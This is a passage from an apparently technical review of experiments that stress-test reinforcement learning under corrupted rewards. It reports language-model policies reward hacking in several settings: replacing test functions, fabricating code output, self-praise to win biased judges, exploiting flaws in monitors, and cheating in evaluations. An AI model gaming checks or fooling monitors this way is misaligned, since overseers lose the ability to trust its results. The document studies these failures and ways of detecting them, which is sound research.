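Lv and colleagues reported much greater tolerance of flipped rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems without a KL penalty, and raised the share of questions with flipped rewards from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points. The model scored about 5% on MATH-500 before training. Its best score was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, where J is 0.2. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

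Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, using 16 answers per group. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the fraction passed. With whole-group flips, the average of two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the clean score of 89.0% at every rate tested up to 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. These estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the clean score runs from -2.9 to +1.8 points, and it accounts only for variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems.

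Flipping single answers was more harmful. The table compares the best validation scores when the flip rate was 10%. GLM4-9B is another open model.

| Corruption at 10% | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All results for a whole group | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One unit test, for a whole group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All results for a single answer | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| One unit test, for a single answer | 85.4% | 87.5% |

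Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, but the pattern holds for both models. At least under GRPO, it contradicts Lv and colleagues' view that flipping single answers hardly matters. One likely cause is that a flip creates advantages in groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which would otherwise have none. A claim that a method "tolerates 10% noise" is therefore incomplete without the level at which the experimenter applied the flips.

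The measured effect of noise also depends on the score used. At a group flip rate of 40%, Qwen3-8B's best pass@1, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt, fell from 81.4% to 75.6%. Its best pass@16, the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts, was 89.4% with or without the noise, so the noise made the model less reliable but did not reduce the number of problems it could solve.

### When random errors cost more than time

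Tolerance varies between models. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B learned less than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and it tolerated noise poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness holds mainly for models that already reason well, and consider weaker ones of limited practical interest. But anyone applying this result to a new model or task has to know in advance whether the model reasons well on that task, and one that reasons well about school maths may be weak elsewhere.

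A KL penalty changes the theory, because training settles where the pull towards the reference model balances the push from the reward. A noisier reward pushes less, so the balance point moves closer to the reference model. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are wrong, and training on clean rewards with the penalty leaves 18% wrong. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, the same penalty would leave about 28% wrong with the verifier from the worked example, and further training would not close the gap.

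A fixed amount of training can have a similar effect, since a run that learns at 61% of the speed may stop too early. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues that combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes through the data, and omitted ratio clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and task. Restoring the clipping in a short trial raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so some of the loss came from the training setup. Such losses also motivate methods that use known flip rates to correct the reward.

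Policies tolerated random flips better than some other errors that occurred at a similar rate. Lv and colleagues trained three reward models to accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% on open-ended questions, used each to train a policy, and had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by 25%. A 35% error rate therefore hurt the policy considerably, whereas flipping the rewards for 40% of maths questions had lowered the score by less than 4 points. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scores differ, and because the least accurate reward model also gave scores that varied much less, which by itself weakens the training signal.

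Plesner and colleagues made a closer comparison by replacing the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best validation score was 70.4%, compared with 88.0% under random flips of 30% of groups. The judge recognised over 90% of passing results, and the reward it gave rose while the policy's true score declined. Testing the training method only with random flips would not have revealed this decline. This was a single run, and it doesn't show what the policy learned to exploit.

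### Random rewards that appear to work

If J is 0, the reward contains no information about which answers are right, and the policy should not improve. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards*. As Gupta and Joshi recount, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, close to the 29.1 points it gained from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent maths competition.

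Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to ratio clipping. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping can upset this balance. If an update may raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and doing so more often may have raised its score.

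*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the improvement to the model having seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On this account, the training helped the model recall answers rather than work them out. When the experiment was repeated on RandomCalculation, a set of newly constructed arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most marginal gains, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes to learning the answer format. Inverted rewards quickly destroyed performance.

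*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) disputes both explanations. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper finds that clipping has too small an effect to act as a training signal, and that random rewards can also improve models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model instead.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Contamination explains well why the gains faded on newer problems, but it does not easily explain gains in other model families unless those models were also trained on the benchmark. The RandomCalculation results suggest that models do not learn new arithmetic from random rewards, but they do not explain why MATH-500 scores rose.

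Whichever explanation is right, a robustness test on such a model and benchmark can make a method look more robust than it is. Suppose a new method raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 25 points under heavy noise. That is 86% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. But random rewards alone gave 21.4 points, so only 7.7 points depended on the reward being correct, and the method kept 3.6 of them, or 47%.

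A random-reward run is therefore an essential control, but it is not always enough. Lv and colleagues' result passes this check, because training failed when rewards were flipped for half the questions. They also tried a reward that ignored the answer and counted 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". This reward raised the model's score from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, which is nearly all of the gain from clean rewards. Flipping rewards for 40% of questions preserved about 95% of the clean-reward gain when measured from the starting score, but only 32% when measured from the phrase-counting score.

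That second figure is rough. It compares the peaks of fluctuating curves, and the phrases came from a model trained on clean rewards, so they may indirectly carry some information about what works. The phrase-counting reward was also unstable, and the policy eventually kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer. Even so, the result suggests that the model tolerated so much noise because it needed only a weak signal to adopt a way of working that it had largely learned before this training began.

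A simpler version of this control rewards only the required format. Zhu and Kang found that training entirely on wrong labels did no better than rewarding the format alone. Without that baseline, an improvement over the untrained model could have been mistaken for learning from noisy labels.

The same problem can arise inside the corrupted reward. Plesner and colleagues flipped the test results but left a penalty for missing code blocks intact. At a group flip rate of 50%, the test results carried no information on average, yet Qwen3-8B reached a best score of 59.9%, up from 48.7% before training. The intact penalty probably accounts for at least part of this gain. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the model gained only 0.6 points at J = 0, so its larger gains at higher J are better evidence that it learned from the noisy verdicts.

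As further controls, Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family and using benchmarks released after the model's training data was collected. Newly generated problems serve the same purpose, provided the model has room to improve on them. These checks matter because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, the family in which researchers first observed the effect of random rewards.

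## Testing with planted systematic errors and loopholes

A researcher can plant systematic errors in the reward, which a policy can exploit, unlike random flips. A handful of these errors can do more damage than a high rate of random ones.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that two corrupt states can be enough to make an agent fail. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward, which differ if the state is corrupt. They deliberately made the problem easy by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, that good rewards are common, and that at most two states are corrupt.

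Suppose there are 100 states with true rewards between 0.01 and 1. State A is worth 0.01 but shows a reward of 1, state B is worth 1 but shows 0.01, and the other 98 show their true rewards. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in A and loses 0.99 per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. In the worst case, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones does equally badly, because it would observe the same rewards if A were the best state.

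A small experiment had the same result. On a grid of 25 tiles, four good tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. Everitt and colleagues also tried quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the tiles whose observed reward is above a threshold. Depending on the threshold, its average true reward was 0.67 to 0.77 with four good tiles, but 0.05 to 0.38 with one.

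Quantilisation helps because the corrupt state is the one that a maximising agent prefers. Everitt and colleagues point out that its extra randomness would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. A test with random corruption could therefore make quantilisation look useless.

### Two strategies under two verifiers

For a language model, strategies take the place of states. Suppose a policy's honest attempts at a task succeed 31% of the time, and 2% of its outputs use a trick that is never correct but always accepted by the verifier. The verifier makes no other mistakes. Of every 10,000 outputs, 200 use the trick and 9,800 × 0.69 = 6,762 are honest failures. That makes 6,962 incorrect outputs, so the false positive rate is 200 / 6,962 = 2.9%.

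A second verifier is not specifically vulnerable to the trick but flips 20% of its verdicts at random. On average, an honest attempt then earns 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.386, and the trick earns 0.20.

| | Verifier that always accepts the trick | Verifier with 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at the start | 2.9% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 20% |
| Youden's J at the start | 0.97 | 0.60 |
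| Average reward for honest work | 0.31 | 0.386 |
| Average reward for the trick | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The first verifier is better on both error rates and on J, but it rewards the trick more than three times as much as honest work, while the second rewards honest work almost twice as much as the trick. If training on the first verifier raises the trick's share of outputs to half, the average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.66, the share of correct outputs falls from 30% to 16%, and the false positive rate reaches 59%.

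However, the policy will not necessarily adopt the trick. The trick's reward advantage shrinks as honest answers improve, and the policy has to produce the trick before training can reinforce it. If 2% of answers use the trick, it appears in about 8% of groups of four answers and about 28% of groups of 16. On a task that the policy learns quickly, honest answers may earn as much reward as the trick before it becomes common.

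### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the checker for their arithmetic task to see which of these outcomes followed. They tuned the difficulty so that two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an accurate checker. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, each with 64 problems and four answers per problem. No problem appeared twice, so the training outputs gave unbiased estimates of accuracy and both error rates.

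The table shows how often the trained models solved 500 fresh problems in a single attempt (pass@1).

| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
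| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call it a delay when accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. They found delays under random errors and under systematic false negatives, although OLMo's 80.0% is a large loss to call a delay. The near-miss and "Certainly" errors led to a plateau, where accuracy rises and then stalls. The "python" error led to collapse.

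The two words had such different effects because they led policies to answer differently. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then solved the problem as usual, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

In the near-miss runs, the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from. Even the gain before a plateau may overstate what the policy learned. Untrained Qwen scored 53.3% when Egashira and colleagues lowered its sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which makes its choices less random. Training tends to have a similar effect, which could account for much of the rise from 20.6% to 64.3%. The "Certainly" policy had also become less reliable, but it still solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

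False negatives did much less harm, even at extreme rates. In one run, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate began near 100%. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repeated words, and both then learned arithmetic. But a policy can escape false negatives only if it controls what triggers them. If the checker had rejected every answer to one type of problem, the policy would have had nothing to learn from on that type.

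The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but not for an instruction-tuned Qwen model. The Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the most destructive error in the table had no effect on it. The near-miss error made it collapse at almost every tolerance that Egashira and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did not train it to do better.

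### Conditional advantage and trigger frequency

To predict the outcome of a planted error, Egashira and colleagues measure whether outputs with the trigger tend to be better or worse than their rivals:

conditional advantage of trigger t = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

A*(y) is the advantage that output y would get from the oracle's rewards. In the primes example, the correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the three wrong answers has −0.58. A phrase's conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2 = +0.58 if it appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

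They then sampled 10,240 answers from untrained OLMo and listed the three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. For each of about 60 phrases, they trained a model using a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
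| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads even if it is rare, because both the faulty reward and the correct rewards make it more common. Eventually every answer contains it and learning stalls, but accuracy stays fairly high because the behaviour that accompanies the phrase is sound. With a negative conditional advantage, the faulty reward makes the phrase more common while the correct rewards make it less common, so its initial frequency can decide whether it spreads. "Let me verify" was rare enough to fade away. "Reason step by" was initially about twice as common, and the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

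The initial error rate would not have predicted these results. Each of the four phrases initially appeared in fewer than 13% of answers, but final accuracy ranged from 2% to 89%. OLMo reached 87.4% even with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

The results for the four phrases do not fit Gupta and Joshi's summary rule that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Accuracy barely fell for "let me verify", which has a negative product, but fell almost completely for "reason step by", which has a more negative one. The losses for the two phrases with positive products were in between. The sign of the advantage and the initial frequency therefore have to be considered separately.

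The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the error and training was almost normal. Comparing the two strategies explains the difference, since a trigger that earns the false reward half the time is no longer worth exploiting once honest attempts succeed more than half the time. Conditional advantage depends only on the oracle's rewards, so it cannot explain the difference.

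### A smaller error that does more harm

Egashira and colleagues also cut the near-miss region in half, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only above the true answer or only below it, rather than on both sides. This can only lower the initial false positive rate, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 80 and the checker accepts anything from 72 to 88. A policy prone to small mistakes does best by aiming at 80, since that leaves the most room on both sides. This symmetric error stops rewarding further precision but doesn't reward a bias. If the checker accepts only 80 to 88, the safest target is 84, because aiming at 80 risks falling just short. This one-sided error therefore trains the policy to overestimate.

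Replacing the faulty checker with the oracle on one training step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into something close to a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required the oracle on every second step.

In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and the false positive rate still rose to 100%, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Because the faulty checker then gave every answer the same reward, the policy learned only from the oracle steps. Anyone who judged this remedy by the faulty checker's error rate would conclude that it had failed.

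### Biases planted in a judge

Arithmetic has a cheap and exact oracle, which open-ended writing lacks. For such tasks, a language model often scores each response against a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a known bias to such a judge:

observed reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

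Here b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a warm closing tone, praise of the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. Wang and colleagues planted each feature in two tasks, instruction following and health question answering, and trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO.

Unlike a trigger that is always accepted, the bonus leaves the rest of the score intact, so a good response with the feature still beats a bad one with it. Even so, the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were the warm tone in the instruction task and the fixed format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suggest that those features were too rare there for the policy to find in the time available.

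They dated the start of hacking to the step by which a gap had appeared between the observed reward and the ordinary judge's score, and the feature had appeared in a sizeable share of top-scoring outputs. They then compared this step with how often the feature had accompanied good responses in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means successful responses used the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

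| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, features that correlated with good work were exploited sooner. This order comes from only six runs, but it matches what Egashira and colleagues found for phrases, and it held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. The step at which hacking began is less certain. In the format run, it falls between 301 and 443, depending on the thresholds.

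How fast a bias spread after that depended partly on how hard the feature was to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the required words every time but produced the fixed format in only 66% of attempts. The format was also the slowest to spread in training. A larger bonus did not speed it up, since the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring outputs at every bonus size tested.

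Errors that the policy exploited later could still do more damage. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 43.2 when the reward favored a warm tone, which the policy exploited first, and fell to 36.1 when the reward favored self-praise, which the policy exploited last. The self-praise run showed no hacking by step 400, so stopping there would have missed it.

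The choice of oracle also affected which policy scored higher. After training on instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, while the cleanly trained policy scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where another language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model also favors the hacked style. CHERRL's clean score may have the same problem, since it also comes from a language model and "clean" means only that nobody added a bias to it.

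CHERRL records when hacking starts, so researchers can also use it to test detection methods. An agent that compared outputs from different stages of training, without access to the planted bias, found hacking in all six runs. Monitors that examined fixed samples one step at a time missed the hacking in three of those runs. The comparison included no runs without hacking, so it does not give a false alarm rate.

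### Environments with a loophole

A researcher can leave a gap in the training environment and wait for the policy to find it, instead of adding a false reward for some feature. Researchers who do this usually keep a protected copy of the tests as the oracle.

*Steering RL Training*, a project that compared remedies for reward hacking, used medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A submission could replace the function that was supposed to test it. The prompt included the function's name but did not describe the weakness. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to exploit it in only 0.09% of outputs, or about once every four training steps at 256 outputs per step. In every run without a remedy, the model learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. In later tests, 79% of outputs passed only by hacking, and another 14% were correct but still tried to replace the function.

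This is far below the frequency at which "let me verify" faded away. One plausible reason is that the arithmetic policy soon got most answers right without its trigger, whereas honest attempts at hard programming problems scored far lower than hacking. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in another coding environment, where hacking emerged most easily when honest rewards were scarce. The policy's early attempts to hack failed and it backed off, but later attempts succeeded and hacking reached 99.9% of outputs. A test that ended between these two phases would have made the policy look safe.

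*Steering RL Training* then added a monitor that flagged hacks. Flagged outputs either received a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution or were screened out of the update. When the monitor was perfect, hacking fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the policies wrote better code than one trained without the loophole. Screening worked slightly less well because the policy could still receive rewards for correct solutions that also tried to replace the function, so these attempts became more frequent.

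The project also degraded the perfect monitor by flipping some of its labels, which amounts to a random-error test of the monitor. Suppose it is right with probability a on every output, and honest attempts succeed with probability s:

average reward for a hack = 1 − a

average reward for an honest attempt = s − (1 − a)

Hacking earns more reward on average than trying to solve the problem whenever the policy's solve rate s is below 2(1 − a), where a is the monitor's accuracy. Even with a 90% accurate monitor, this is true of the hardest problems, those the policy solves less than 20% of the time. With a 70% accurate monitor, the threshold rises to 60%. In the experiment, hacking averaged 15% with the 90% monitor, and one run learned the hack.

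A real monitor did better than the one simulated with random flips, despite being less accurate. It was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was right only 80% of the time during training with the penalty, yet the trained policies did not hack at all. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. The 80% figure is also almost no guide to how well the probe caught hacks, because these runs contained at most three hacks each, so nearly all of its mistakes must have been false alarms on innocent code. A synthetic test can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

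### When the policy does not take the bait

A loophole tests a remedy only if an unprotected policy would exploit it, and many policies do not. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target and can edit both its solution and the file that tests it. A separate program checks the arithmetic exactly. Gupta and Joshi report that only two of eight models learned to hack this environment through reinforcement learning alone.

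Earlier training can affect whether a model hacks. After fine-tuning on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacks, two of six models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Both were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B hacked little or not at all. Removing the examples that failed the exact check prevented the hacking learned from fine-tuning.

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a larger attempt to produce reward hacking that mostly failed. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and one secure verifier. It tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine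 attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

Fine-tuning on examples of 13 exploits suggested that hacking was limited more by inclination than by ability. After this training, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each succeeded on about 35% of problems with 13 new kinds of exploit when asked to hack. Without the request, GPT-OSS still hacked about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%.

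If a researcher had tested a remedy on the Qwen models in this environment, hacking would have stayed low whether or not the remedy worked. The smaller Qwen3-4B hacked readily in the LeetCode setup, so the model family alone does not explain the result. The LeetCode setup had the same loophole in every problem, while EleutherAI spread many kinds of loophole across its problems. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models do not readily generalize hacking from one problem to another. Whatever the cause, to show that a method prevents hacking, researchers also need a run without the method in which the same policy hacks.

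Other tests check whether finished models take shortcuts, without training them on the flawed reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs. The tasks kept weaknesses that are common in such tests, including grading files the model could access, but had no planted exploits. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

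On harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, the rates were 1.8%, 1.2% and 22.3%. The first two increases are too small to be conclusive on their own, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about hard ones. Closing off the shortcuts cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely changed how often the models succeeded.

Thaman also counts an exploit when the final answer is correct, so these figures are not false positive rates. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current models. However, the UK's AI Security Institute still found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

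### Planted errors and found ones

Researchers tend to plant errors that the policy is likely to exploit. Egashira and colleagues picked phrases that the policy already used, and *Steering RL Training* looked for a setting in which a small model would learn to hack without encouragement. These results show what an exploitable error can do, but not how often real verifiers contain one. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the false positives of leaky unit tests did not grow over 800 training steps.

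Most of these tests also plant one flaw at a time, but flaws can interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejected English with the one that accepted "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the English trigger, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error had caused this alone. Testing a verifier's known flaws separately may therefore miss the worst outcome.

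Knowing about a flaw in advance also makes it easier to remedy. A perfect monitor for the LeetCode loophole exists only because its designers knew which function to watch. Experiments with that monitor test how to respond to a hack that has already been detected. In ordinary training, someone must first recognise that an unfamiliar way of earning reward is a hack, and the policy may change its method once a monitor starts to penalise it. *Steering RL Training* reports that some policies learned to exploit flaws in the monitors themselves.

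A planted trigger usually has either its full effect or none, while a real judge may favour a quality such as confidence by degrees, and more on some prompts than on others. Preference labels can have the same kind of fault, and Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that noise tied to features of the answers can cause a method designed for noisy labels to fail. A planted keyword cannot imitate this kind of preference, because confidence is sometimes justified. Removing every trace of the keyword does no harm, but removing every trace of confidence would make some good answers worse.

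## Testing learned reward models against a stronger reference model

A third kind of test uses two reward models. The stronger one, called the gold model, stands in for human judgment and labels pairs of answers. The weaker one, the proxy, learns from those labels and gets some things wrong. The experimenter then optimises a policy against the proxy and scores the policy's outputs with the gold model. The proxy's errors are learned, like those of a real reward model, rather than chosen in advance by a researcher, yet every output has a known intended reward. The drawback is that the gold model, which supplies this intended reward, has errors of its own.

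### The design and its curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth.
2. This gold model compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and always preferred the one it scored higher. That gave 100,000 labels with no random noise, a tenth of which they held back for validation.
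3. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other labels.
4. They optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its outputs with both models.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's weights alone, but the kept answers have a different distribution from ordinary ones:

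KL divergence from the starting policy = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and keeping the best of 60,000 gives 10.0 nats.

With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

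reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · ln d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient a controls the early rise in R, and b controls the later decline. Both can differ between methods and proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 under best-of-n sampling. The gain, d(a − bd), peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero, at d = a/(2b) = 2. The KL divergence there is 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples, and the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 standard deviation. At n = 60,000, d is 3.16 and the gain is 3.16 × (1 − 0.79) = 0.66 standard deviations, so sampling about 400 times as many answers loses a third of the improvement.

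For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.5, where the KL divergence is about 20 nats and the gain is 0.90. At four times that divergence, the gain falls to 0.55.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score took far more KL divergence to peak and then to fall under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling, so equal KL divergence does not mean an equal amount of optimisation.

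A KL penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve its gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. When methods are compared, one that merely slows training will look robust if the experiment ends after a fixed number of steps. Researchers can compare methods more fairly by running each one past its peak gold score and measuring both the height of the peak and the size of the fall.

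*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curves to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4, and the reinforcement learning formula fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the amount of preference data affects the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under this law, going from 600 to 10,300 comparisons brings half of the improvement that going from 600 to 300,000 would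 bring.

Aouad and colleagues then drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The same law still explained about 95% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 97% to 99% without noise. However, Bradley–Terry noise mostly reverses pairs with similar scores, so it is milder than flipping a third of all labels at random. The fit also concerns the shape of the growth, and noise can lower every point on a curve without changing its shape.

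### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Human annotators often disagree, but the gold model's labels in the original design were perfectly consistent. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) therefore flipped 25% of the labels in one version of their experiment. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion.

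They wanted to know whether an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answer, would be less prone to over-optimisation than a single proxy. They trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose all five proxies score a good answer 1.5, so its combined score is 1.5 under every rule. The table shows the combined scores of a bad answer.

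| Scores for the bad answer | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If only one proxy overrates the bad answer, the mean still ranks it above the good one, but the two cautious rules do not. If all five overrate it, none of the rules corrects the error.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean over-optimised with flipped labels. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its gold score.

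Coste and colleagues also found that flipping labels made the five proxies disagree much more from the start, and the cautious rules act on disagreement. Random flips may have added just the kind of error that an ensemble can remove, so the results may not show that ensembles are especially useful whenever labels are bad.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data, for tasks including summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about outputs from a policy optimised against one of them. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed most.

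Ensembles helped, particularly when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n summarisation with 3-billion-parameter reward models, summaries chosen using such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' work, reached 87.3%, and single models averaged 85.3%.

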